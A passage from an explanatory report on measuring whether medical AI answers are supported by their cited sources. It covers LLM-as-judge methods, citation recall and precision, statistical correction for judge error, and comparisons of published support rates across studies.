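The best defense against a judge that fills gaps from memory is to ask it for the supporting span, the exact words in the passage that support the claim. P2 contains no dose for amlodipine, so the judge has no dose to copy. If it invents a span, software can search the passage for those words and reject the span when they are missing.

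A quoted span is less useful when the claim and passage share most of their words. The judge could copy "7.5 mg once a week" as support for a daily dose, although a reader would probably notice the mismatch. Among the model errors that Seo and colleagues confirmed, 47% came from overlooking a detail in the statement and 37% from misreading the evidence. The judge should therefore quote a separate span for each detail that could cause harm if wrong, including the dose, the frequency, the population and the direction of a comparison.

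An automated check should look for text that limits or reverses a quoted span, as well as for the span itself. In the case Zhou and colleagues describe, the rejected line of reasoning did appear in the explanation, so a search for the exact words would have confirmed the judge's mistake.

### Second opinions from models and clinicians

Several judges are more useful for finding doubtful claims than for settling them by vote. The two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same answer on 85.3% of the clear pairs in Seo and colleagues' collection and 69.2% of the ambiguous pairs. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to check a claim again, since either one judge is wrong or the standard is unclear. But the two models still agreed on most of the ambiguous pairs, so agreement does not show that a claim is straightforward.

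Voting fails when the judges share a weakness. With the incomplete record, Gemini caught one of the 24 outdated citations and Gemma caught none, so requiring three of the four judges to object could have caught at most one. Sending a citation for review if any judge objected would have caught at least nine. Running the same judge repeatedly helps even less. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, on average, 87% of a model's answers to the same problem agreed, although most of the answers were wrong.

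The judges also need to work separately. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which judges moved toward earlier scores they had seen, even when told to disregard them. Each judge should also give a reason from a fixed list. When the judges in Shah and colleagues' test saw only the documents, three of them objected to 19 to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the current document, but never on the grounds that the document was out of date. Counting every objection as a vote would have made those answers look outdated.

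Clinicians are the natural choice for judging borderline claims, but their time is limited. In Zhou and colleagues' study, expert evaluation took about 62 hours, compared with 52 minutes for GPT-4o-mini. Screening can reduce the work. In Seo and colleagues' study, it left reviewers only a fifth of the pairs to read.

Clinicians need a written standard as much as automated judges do. The three experts who rated the accuracy of the postoperative answers agreed only moderately on some versions, with a kappa of 0.405 for the fine-tuned one. Seo and colleagues asked reviewers whether the model's reasoning about each pair was correct and whether any point was debatable. Clinicians could review a judge's reasoning in the same way, with the claim, the passages, the proposed premise and the chosen standard in front of them. Reasoning they marked incorrect would identify a judge error, and points they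 marked debatable would show where the standard needs a clearer rule.

If clinicians review only borderline claims, some misses will go undetected. The judges raised no objection to most of the outdated citations they missed because of the incomplete record, so nothing would have marked those citations as borderline. A hospital should therefore also have clinicians review a random sample of the claims that the judge accepted, with extra checks on doses, contraindications and advice for pregnant patients or children.

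## Turning labels into a score

A hospital comparing two systems needs a few figures that summarize thousands of labels. The most common is the share of claims that are attributable, which *MedRAGChecker* reports as faithfulness. For an answer with n claims:

- **Support rate** = attributable claims / n
- **Contradiction rate** = contradicted claims / n

A stricter score is the share of answers in which every claim is attributable. The running example scores as follows.

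| Score | Strict standard | Permissive standard |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Not contradicted | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Every claim attributable | No | No |

A developer could therefore report 20%, 40% or 80% for the same explanation, without changing a single word of it.

Long answers often fail the every-claim test. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, a typical answer written without retrieval contained 28 clinical claims. If each claim had a 95% chance of being attributable, independently of the others, 24% of such answers would pass. If the chance were 99%, 75% would pass.

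The score also depends on whether each answer or each claim gets equal weight. Suppose one answer has two claims, both attributable, and another has 18, of which nine are attributable. The average of the two answers' support rates is 75%, but only 55% of the 20 claims are attributable.

### Supported, or merely not contradicted

In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, the judge classed 53% of 200 audited claims as entailed and 1% as contradicted, but the abstract reports "99% claim-support agreement". Many readers would take that to mean the sources supported 99% of the claims.

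Even a citation to the wrong paper can easily avoid contradicting a claim. A neurologist had separately flagged two of the cited papers as retrieval errors. These papers appeared seven times in the sample, and the judge labeled the claim neutral each time, so all seven errors count toward the 99%.

One problem with the 53% is that the judge read only abstracts, and a guideline's abstract often lists the topics covered without giving the advice. It found entailment for 67% of the 116 claims in the lowest evidence tier, which relied on single studies, but for none of the seven claims in the highest tier, five of which cited the same guideline. Another problem is that the researchers balanced the sample across tiers as far as they could, so a sample reflecting the system's normal output could give a different figure.

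The "hallucination rate" in *MedRAGChecker* counts only contradicted claims, so a model can have a low rate even when few of its claims are supported. The table shows three sets of results for the model Med-Qwen2-7B on MedRedQA, the set of health questions from Reddit.

| Checker | Supported (%) | "Hallucination rate" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full *MedRAGChecker* system | 84.2 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4 | 52.1 |
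| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 5.6 |

GPT-4o labeled more than 80% of the claims neutral, so its labels give both the lowest hallucination rate and the lowest support rate of the three. The full system also uses its own claim extractor and a knowledge graph, so the rows differ in more than the judge. Still, readers can't tell from these figures whether the model's answers were well supported.

*MedRAGChecker* also measures claim recall, the share of claims in a reference answer that the retrieved passages support, which helps locate the cause of low support. Based on GPT-4.1's labels, claim recall was about 98% for questions about research abstracts and 16% for the Reddit questions. The passages retrieved for the Reddit questions rarely covered what the doctors had written, so improving retrieval would be a sensible first step.

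The self-knowledge score is harder to interpret. It is the share of claims the judge still accepts when it checks them again without any passages. *MedRAGChecker* treats this as a measure of how much the answering model relied on its own knowledge. But an empty set of passages cannot support any claim, so the judge's acceptance of 20% to 33% of them also suggests that it was using background knowledge.

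### Citation recall and precision

When an explanation includes citations, a checker can score the statements and the citations separately. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures:

- **Citation recall** = statements fully supported by their citations / statements that need support
- **Citation precision** = citations that support their statement / all citations

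A system that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts toward precision if the statement's citations fully support it together but none does alone. Suppose the first of an explanation's three sentences is "Non-selective beta blockers can provoke bronchospasm, and calcium-channel blockers are first-line drugs for hypertension", and it cites P1 and P2. The second gives amlodipine's starting dose and cites P2. The third describes a side effect and cites nothing. Only the first sentence is fully supported, so recall is 1/3. Its two citations count, but the one for the dose does not, so precision is 2/3. The usual combined score, F1, is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, or 0.44.

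Liu and colleagues had people apply these measures to four AI search engines, using the "according to" test from AIS. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%. The definitions are still useful, but these figures are dated because the answers come from early 2023.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automates both measures with an NLI classifier. For recall, the classifier takes all of a sentence's cited passages as one premise. For precision, a citation fails if the cited passages together do not fully support the sentence. It also fails if its own passage does not support the sentence by itself and the other cited passages do. The automatic labels matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

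*ALiiCE* (2024) points out a flaw in the precision rule. If one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports half of it, the rule marks the second as irrelevant, although a reader might find it useful. Scoring citations claim by claim avoids this problem.

### The medical version and its check against doctors

*MedCite* adapts these measures to medicine. Recall still requires full support, but a citation counts toward precision if it supports at least part of its statement, even if the statement as a whole lacks support. For example, the sentence "Calcium-channel blockers are first-line drugs for hypertension, and amlodipine is usually started at 5 mg daily", with a citation to P2, has a recall of 0 under all three methods. The citation's precision is 1 in *MedCite* and 0 in the other two, so precision figures from different papers may not be comparable.

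The instructions for annotators also cover cases like claim c2, where an article discusses a class of treatments and the statement names one member of the class. The article then counts as partial support at most. This rule is close to the strict standard, and it would lower the recall of a system that correctly applied class-wide advice to individual drugs.

The researchers compared several judges' labels with those of medical doctors. The table gives Cohen's kappa for some of the judges, and the last row shows how well the doctors agreed with one another.

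| Judge | Kappa, recall | Kappa, precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| UltraMedical (medical model) | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| SciFive-MedNLI (medical NLI classifier) | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Doctors with one another | 0.83 | 0.66 |

*MedCite* concludes that automatic evaluation agrees well with experts, but every judge model agreed with the doctors much less than the doctors agreed with each other. Medical training did not help the judges much. These models are now old, and a newer one may do better, but a developer would have to test it against clinicians to know.

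*MedCite* also shows that citation scores and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Giving Llama 3 8B retrieved documents before it answered raised its accuracy on yes-or-no medical questions from 71% to 83%, but citation recall fell from 59% to 49%. The citations came from a separate search after the answer was written, which can find support for a statement that does not help answer the question.

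### Which claims to count

A support rate depends heavily on its denominator. Liu and colleagues count every statement about the outside world, however obvious, because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* audited only claims with a citation, which made up 37% of the system's claims, and found that the cited abstract entailed 53% of the claims it audited. If that rate held for every cited claim, about 20% of all the system's claims would have had a citation whose abstract entailed them.

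The paper argues that the other 63% are still traceable, because the model wrote every answer from a stored list of evidence. A clinician can search that list for support, but the list does not show that any item supports a particular claim.

Unanswered questions also affect the denominator, so a system can raise its score by skipping hard questions. In Liu and colleagues' audit, one search engine declined to answer 22.7% of queries while the others answered almost all, though declining did not give that engine an advantage. A fair comparison of two systems uses only the questions both answered and reports separately how many each declined.

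Padding can also raise a score. Suppose the model in the running example added five sentences that restated P1 and P2. Its support rate on the strict standard would rise from 20% to 60%, and its contradiction rate would fall from 20% to 10%, even though every original error remained. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which the answer was a copy of the top retrieved passage, cited to that passage, and it got almost perfect citation scores. Their other measures revealed the problem, because the copied passages read unnaturally as answers and a shortened copy left out much of what the question asked for.

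Liu and colleagues suspected that real systems also benefited from copying. Copied text usually matches its source but may not fit the question. The engines with more precise citations tended to give answers that people found less useful (a correlation of −0.96, though from only four engines).

Reporting the number of unsupported claims per answer, as well as their share, makes padding visible. In the padded example, the number stays at four. The checker can also merge repeated claims and leave out those irrelevant to the recommendation, although deciding which ones are relevant takes judgment.

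### Weighting claims by possible harm

A plain support rate counts every claim equally. An alternative gives each claim a weight and divides the total weight of the attributable claims by the total weight of all claims. In the running example, suppose claims about doses and contraindications (c2, c3 and c5) have a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1. The total weight is 11. On the permissive standard, c1 and c2 contribute 4, so the score is 36% instead of 40%. On the strict standard, the score falls from 20% to 9%.

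The weights are open to dispute, and a developer could choose ones that favored its own system. *MedRAGChecker* avoids weights by also calculating the contradiction rate for safety-critical claims alone, such as those linking a drug to a disease or a side effect. The two rates can rank models differently. Meditron3 had a lower contradiction rate than Med-Qwen2 overall (7.6% against 8.0%) but a higher one for safety-critical claims (8.2% against 7.7%).

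Like the hallucination rate, this safety score does not count claims that no passage addresses, such as an invented dose. For doses and contraindications, a hospital should therefore count every claim that is not attributable.

### Claims from one answer are not independent

If retrieval fails for a question, most claims in the answer are likely to lack support, so ten claims from one answer provide less information than ten claims from ten different answers. Suppose a test covers 100 answers with ten claims each, and 60% of the claims are supported. Treating the 1,000 claims as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.2, the sample provides as much information as about 357 independent claims, and the margin is about 5 points.

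The 200 claims in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* came from at most 34 answers. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 60% for the entailment rate, which is almost exactly what 200 independent claims would produce. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since claims from the same answer may be correlated.

A simple way to estimate the uncertainty in a score is to resample whole answers. The analyst draws answers at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated scores shows the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, resamples 82 papers this way, keeping all the comparisons from each paper together.

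### Correcting for a judge's errors

If clinicians have labeled a sample of claims, an analyst can use the labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then adjust the score for the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of attributable claims that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of other claims that it rejects.

Let θ be the true support rate. The judge accepts some claims correctly and others by mistake, so the rate it reports is

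p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for model judges:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.80, or about 69%. Counting claims gives the same answer. If 1,100 of 1,600 claims are supported, the judge accepts 935 of them and 25 of the other 500, which is 960 claims, or 60%. The true rate is higher than the reported one because this judge mostly errs by rejecting supported claims.

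The error rates are also estimates. The corrected rate would be 73% if the sensitivity were 0.80 and 65% if it were 0.90. The study of scientific reviews measured its judge on only 164 labeled pairs, then used the result to correct figures from 65,704 pairs. It randomly varied the error rates each time it resampled the papers, so its confidence intervals included uncertainty from both the error rates and the sample of papers.

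### When the correction fails

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose answers carry no information. Any error in the numerator is divided by J, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes 1.25 points when J is 0.8 and 10 points when J is 0.1.

A weak judge is especially misleading when it reports almost no problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in AI agents handling transactions. In one test it reported no defects, but according to the paper, such a result cannot put any limit on the true rate without human labels. The 1% contradiction rate in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* needs similar caution because the researchers tried the judge's prompt on ten claims, too few to measure how many contradictions it misses.

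When a label is rare, false alarms can also outnumber real cases. Suppose 1% of claims are contradicted, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 3% of the rest. It will report a contradiction rate of 3.9%, and about three-quarters of its warnings will be wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds that using error rates from a conveniently chosen validation set can make the corrected rate wrong, since the judge may do worse on the material that matters most. For example, a judge validated on plain statements about drug classes may have quite different error rates on claims about doses that depend on several conditions.

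Comparing two systems is even riskier, because the judge may be less accurate on one system's answers than on the other's. Suppose system A copies the wording of guidelines and system B paraphrases it. The judge has a specificity of 0.95 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B, because it rejects some of B's correct paraphrases.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True support rate | 70% | 75% |
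| Rate the judge reports | 68% | 61% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 62.5% |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 70% | 75% |

Using A's error rates for both systems makes B look 7.5 points worse when it is actually 5 points better.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two models had answered biology exam questions, and one of the judges had a J of 0.18 for the first model's answers and 0.53 for the second's. A correction that applied the same error rates to both models confidently favored the wrong one. In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference in J, this correction was less accurate than the uncorrected scores.

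Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system before sharing error rates between them. Sharing is unsafe if the estimates clearly differ, but a difference close to zero does not prove that it is safe, particularly when the two systems have similar scores.

A method called PPI++ is usually more stable when the judge is weak. It starts from the clinicians' labels and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

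estimate = clinicians' rate on the labeled claims + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabeled claims − judge's rate on the labeled claims).

The analyst chooses λ, the weight given to the judge's verdicts, to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a judge that adds little information has little influence. For example, suppose clinicians find 66% of the labeled claims attributable, while the judge accepts 58% of those claims and 60% of the unlabeled ones. With λ = 1, the 2-point difference between the judge's rates is added to the clinicians' 66%, giving an estimate of 68%. The drawback is that clinicians generally have to label a sample of claims from every system being compared.

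## How often medical systems make unsupported claims

Published estimates of how often medical answers lack support vary widely. In one competition, 8% of one system's citations did not support the sentences they were attached to, compared with 77% of another's. Some of this variation comes from real differences between systems, but much of it depends on what a study counts, which text it accepts as evidence and who judges whether that text supports the answer.

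### Answers that cite web pages

SourceCheckup is an automated pipeline that checks whether the sources cited in a medical answer support its statements. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it to test seven models on 800 common medical questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

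GPT-4o's unsupported statements were probably concentrated in particular answers. If they had been spread evenly, well over half of the answers would have contained at least one, unless most answers were only about two statements long. A clinician who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to check the rest of the answer.

Wu and colleagues report that doctors' independent assessments confirmed their results. In an earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), which used older models, the automated verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. According to *Generating Medical Errors*, a Stanford HAI post about that version, the automated verdicts agreed with the consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

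Even so, if the final pipeline made mistakes at the same 12% rate as the disagreement, and all in the same direction, the true share of unsupported statements for GPT-4o could be as low as 18% or as high as 42%. The models are also old by now, so the study is better evidence that the problem existed than of how common it is in current systems.

### From retrieval to citation

A score for the finished answer does not show whether the search failed or the model misused what the search found. Kim and colleagues examined the two stages separately. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 annotations on 800 answers. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had each answered the same 200 questions with and without retrieval.

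For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages was relevant. The experts also checked whether the passages supported the statements that a correct answer had to contain. The passages supported 40% of these statements for patients' questions and 26% for exam-style questions. A complete answer therefore had to take most of its essential content from the model's own knowledge.

The models also made poor use of the relevant passages they did receive. The experts matched each reference in an answer to the retrieved passages. The table shows the average number of references per answer.

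| Reference points to | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant retrieved passage | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| An irrelevant retrieved passage | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| A source outside the retrieved passages | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Total | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. On average, each question had about 3.5 relevant passages, of which GPT-4o cited about half and Llama about a third.

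Kim and colleagues searched online for the sources in the third row. They could not find 13% of GPT-4o's sources or 77% of Llama's, and many of Llama's had invented titles, authors or journals. Untraceable sources made up just over 1% of all GPT-4o's references and about 29% of all Llama's.

The experts judged relevance against the reference answer, so these figures are not quite support rates. A passage about a side issue could support the sentence that cited it and still count as irrelevant. A model could also cite a relevant passage for a sentence it didn't support.

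The experts also judged whether each statement was true. GPT-4o's statements were true 97.1% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 95.2% when they cited an irrelevant one. Most of these facts probably came from the model's training, so a reader who checked only for truth would rarely notice the irrelevant citations. For Llama, the smaller model, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 85.5%, so an irrelevant citation is a much stronger warning sign that a statement may be false than it is for GPT-4o.

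Retrieval did not make the answers more accurate overall. The share of answers with no factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o (a drop of 12 answers out of 200) and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama (a drop of two). Because these drops are small and experts agreed only moderately about what was true (Krippendorff's alpha 0.51, interpreted much like kappa), they are weak evidence that retrieval did harm, but there is no sign of the expected benefit.

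Kim and colleagues then tried filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query. Together, these changes raised accuracy on difficult exam questions by up to 12 percentage points for Llama and 6.6 for GPT-4o, compared with no retrieval. They did not test whether the citations improved.

In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) tested whether better passages lead to better citations. They gave four models 500 questions from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions, with three or five PubMed abstracts for each question. According to an NLI classifier, the cited abstract supported the sentence in only 27% to 41% of sentence-abstract pairs. The share fell further when the models received more abstracts, up to 15.

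Ma and colleagues also gave the models the abstracts that BioASQ lists as the right ones for each question. The answers improved, but the citations did not, at least not substantially. They conclude that much of the problem lies in how models cite, not in the search.

The true support rate in this study could be well above 41%, because the classifier may wrongly reject some supporting citations and cannot combine evidence from two abstracts. In the comparison of citation checkers described earlier, an NLI classifier called TRUE accepted only 57% of the citations that experts considered supporting. At that rate, a system whose citations were all correct would score 57%. Such a classifier would also shrink any measured improvement from better abstracts, though it would not completely hide a large one.

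### References written from memory

Many people ask a chatbot for references without giving it any documents. *Med-V1* tests how the requested citation format affects the result. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 40 medical questions and asked for references in seven formats. Five were standard styles (NLM, AMA, Vancouver, APA and MLA), and two were bare identifiers (PubMed article numbers and DOIs, the codes that publishers assign to articles).

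GPT-5 extracted each claim and its citation, and software searched PubMed for the cited article. If it found no match, the citation counted as fabricated. If it found one, the small judge model compared the claim with the article's title and abstract, and accepted either partial or full support.

| Format | Citations matched to an article | No support, GPT-4o | No support, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
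| Five standard styles | 45–83% | 43–56% | 45–53% |
| PubMed number | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| DOI | A minority | Over 80% | 48% |

The two columns on support cover only the citations that the software matched to an article.

Every PubMed number matched a real article, but PubMed references had the worst support for the claims they were attached to. PubMed assigns its numbers in sequence, so a made-up number will usually belong to some real article. For example, GPT-5 supplied the number of an article about imaging in keyhole surgery for a claim about emollients (skin moisturizers), and this reference would have passed a check that it exists.

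With APA or MLA references, the software matched about half of the citations at best, and at most 57% of those had support, so no more than about 29% of all the citations passed both tests. Reporting only the support rate for matched citations would leave out every fabricated one.

GPT-5 had about the same rate of unsupported claims as GPT-4o in the standard styles, but it made more claims overall. It wrote between 19 and 36 per answer across the formats, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o and about 10 for human experts. A typical GPT-5 answer therefore contained several times as many unsupported claims as a GPT-4o answer. It also contained more supported ones, up to 8.3 per answer compared with 3.2 for GPT-4o. Both models cited older research than the human experts did, which increases the risk of outdated advice.

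These rates are approximate. The software kept PubMed's closest match, so it could pair an invented reference with a real article and count it as unsupported instead of fabricated. It would also count a genuine source as fabricated if PubMed does not index it. The judge agreed with expert labels about 75% of the time on answers to questions from the same collection.

### The same check on published guidelines

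*Med-V1* also applied its judge to clinical guidelines written by people. It extracted about 57,000 statements, each with a single citation, from 6,152 guideline articles published between 2015 and 2025. The judge found at least partial support for 54% of the statements.

By this measure, 46% of the guideline citations failed, almost the same share as for GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the standard styles. Guideline authors are unlikely to cite as carelessly as a model working from memory, so it is more likely that the method misses support that the papers contain. The judge read only titles and abstracts, while a guideline often cites a detail in the body of a paper, such as the rate of a side effect in one group of patients. The comparison is rough, because the statements are of different kinds and the models' rates exclude citations without a match, but it suggests that the check itself causes a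 large part of the models' apparent failure rate.

The judge labeled about 2,700 guideline statements (5%) as partly or strongly contradicted by their source. Two annotators reviewed 100 of them and confirmed the contradiction in 32. The other 68 included badly worded claims, errors by the judge, and cases that the title and abstract could not settle. When an abstract can't settle a case, a hospital should have someone read the full paper before calling the citation wrong.

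If the same proportion held for all 2,700, about 860 statements, or 1.5% of the total, would conflict with the source they cite. Contradictions the judge missed would add to that number. Of the 32 confirmed cases, 17 concerned how well a treatment works. One guideline stated that leg exercises before knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks.

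A model that repeated this statement would pass a support check against the guideline, and someone would find the error only by comparing the guideline with the trial. For treatments with serious risks, it may be worth checking the guideline's source as well.

### Experts and a model judge the same citations

The BioGen competition, which Gupta and colleagues describe, shows how much the choice of judge can change a rate. Systems answered 30 health questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Each answer could be up to 250 words long and cite up to three PubMed abstracts per sentence. Experts fully assessed 17 entries, and Llama 3.3 judged the same entries.

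Llama, the automatic judge, rated a higher share of citations as supporting their sentences than the experts did for all 17 entries. On average, the experts rated 63% of an entry's citations as supporting, while Llama rated 89% that way. The experts rated an average of 3.3% as contradicting, compared with 1.2% for Llama. The table shows five of the entries, identified by team.

| Entry | Supporting citations, experts (%) | Supporting citations, Llama 3.3 (%) |
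|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, with Llama 8B | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| UAmsterdam, with Llama 70B | 79.0 | 98.2 |
| GEHC | 51.7 | 94.4 |
| uniud, run 1 | 29.4 | 77.2 |
| uniud, run 3 | 22.6 | 41.1 |

The same four entries came last under both methods, so the automatic judge could identify the weakest systems. It was much worse at telling the others apart. It scored the larger Amsterdam model slightly higher than the smaller one, although experts had scored the smaller one 13 points higher. It also gave 94% to an entry for which experts had accepted only about half of the citations.

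The smaller Amsterdam model's citations were more reliable than the larger model's, but experts found at least one supporting citation for 74% of its sentences, compared with 88% for the larger model.

Good answers can also have bad citations. The experts considered 97% of the answers in uniud's run 1 acceptable, meaning that the answers at least partly addressed the question, but only 29% of the run's citations supported the sentences they were attached to. A hospital that tested only the quality of this system's answers would have missed the problem.

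In a separate task in the competition, systems had to find new abstracts that supported or contradicted 194 sentences from earlier answers. Experts assessed one entry per team on ten of the questions. When partial support was counted, the best entries had a precision of 68% for supporting abstracts. For contradicting abstracts, the best precision was about 8%, and the highest score came from the organizers' baseline, a simple search followed by an NLI classifier.

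The task may explain part of this failure. Some of the sentences are definitions, such as "cannabidiol is a chemical found in cannabis", and there may be no paper that contradicts them. If a system lists a paper as contradictory anyway, it loses precision. But if systems are this bad at finding opposing evidence, a low contradiction rate may just mean that the search missed the contradicting papers.

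### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table puts the main results side by side. The last column gives the share that failed each study's own test.

| Study | What it tested | Evidence | Judge | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with web search | Sources the model cited | Automated pipeline | About 30% of statements |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o with retrieval | Passages relevant to the reference answer | Medical experts | 59% of citations to retrieved passages |
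| *Med-V1* | GPT-5 from memory, standard styles | Title and abstract | Small trained model | 45–53% of matched citations |
| *Med-V1* | Published guidelines | Title and abstract | Small trained model | 46% of statements |
| Ma and colleagues | Four models with retrieval | Each cited abstract | NLI classifier | 59–73% of sentence–citation pairs |
| Gupta and colleagues | 17 competition entries | Each cited abstract | Experts | 8–77% of citations |
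| Gupta and colleagues | The same 17 entries | Each cited abstract | Llama 3.3 | 2–59% of citations |

The table does not show that web search works better than retrieval from PubMed, because the studies measured support differently. Wu and colleagues counted statements, while Ma and colleagues counted pairs of sentences and citations, and the two counts can differ as much as citation recall and precision do. *Med-V1* also accepts partial support, so its judge would pass some claims that a stricter one would reject.

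Support rates depend just as much on which evidence the judge can use. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 37% to 85% when the judge could search beyond the quotes. Some errors barely affect any of these rates, such as those in the answers Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim studied, which present real findings about the wrong drug.

The test questions also differ. Exam-style cases contain many details that interfere with search, and Kim and colleagues found less evidence for them than for patients' questions. A system tested on definitions and common symptoms will look better than one tested on complicated cases, even if both follow their sources equally closely.

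Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies, because the systems are given the same questions, evidence and judge. Kim and colleagues' results are good evidence that Llama-3.1-8B invented more references than GPT-4o. But the judge can still be less accurate on one system than another, as the two Amsterdam entries show. To find out how its own system performs, a hospital has to test it on the hospital's own questions and have clinicians label some of the claims.

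### Errors that rubric scores miss

Many medical benchmarks score answers without checking sources. A model marks which criteria each answer meets on a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or should not contain. Farrow and colleagues tested whether these scores fall when an answer contains a serious error.

OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three medical benchmarks. Another model then inserted a single error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. There were 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. To check that the errors mattered, 12 clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

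The rubrics often gave both versions the same score. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no meaningful difference to the score. Rubric writers have to decide in advance what to look for, and they cannot list every wrong statement a model might add.

A separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers supports this explanation. Criteria that named a specific medical fact were twice as likely as other criteria to distinguish the two answers. When the researchers removed those criteria from the most detailed rubrics, the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

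Farrow and colleagues studied false claims, and a rubric is probably even less likely to catch a claim that is merely unsupported. For example, a model might add amlodipine's usual starting dose without a source. The dose is correct, and a typical rubric has no criterion that compares it with the retrieved passages. Checking the answers against retrieved evidence caught some of the errors the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged some of the original answers, so a clinician would need to review its warnings.

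### Few evaluations check the evidence

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, the scoping review of 157 health care studies, found that only 41 evaluated grounding or faithfulness and only 22 (14%) verified the evidence in fine detail. Only 47 evaluated retrieval separately, so in most of the others, readers cannot tell whether a poor result came from the search or the model.

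Checks on the judges were also uncommon. People evaluated the output in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed. Another 41 studies used a language model as a judge, and 15 of them reported a measure to control its biases. Some of these 41 may also be among the 41 studies on grounding.

The review covers studies published up to May 14, 2026, so it misses some of the most detailed recent work. Of the 157 studies, 140 tested their systems only offline, on prepared questions or stored data. The other 17 included some evaluation in a clinical workflow, in a prospective study or after deployment. The review found that few of these 17 checked claims closely or examined how the system handled contradictory evidence, so there is very little evidence about how often clinicians see unsupported claims in the systems they already use.

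## What a support score leaves out

A system could score 100% for support and still give bad advice. Its sources could be wrong, or it could leave out the most important fact. The score also doesn't measure whether the model used the passages it cites, or whether readers are right to trust the result.

### Supported but wrong, correct but unsupported

Advice from an outdated guideline can pass a support check, and the open web has much worse sources. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied health answers from two AI search services, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. When asked whether a medication worked, one service cited paid advertisements without labeling them as such. Another answer cited a press release from the American College of Pediatricians without explaining that the College is a socially conservative advocacy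 group. A claim that accurately repeated either source would still pass the check.

The opposite problem is a correct answer that no retrieved passage contains. Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, looked for such answers using 59 questions about US guidelines on preventive care. Their best system, built on Llama-3.1-8B, retrieved three passages per question and answered 71% of the questions correctly, but the passages contained the answer for only 57.6% of all 59 questions.

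The researchers then sorted the 59 answers by two tests. Software checked whether the passages contained the reference answer, and a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored how closely the system's answer followed the passages. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Judge: answer follows the passages | Judge: answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contain the reference answer | 29 ("effective use") | 5 ("information blindness") |
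| Passages do not contain it | 20 ("lucky guess") | 5 ("correct rejection") |

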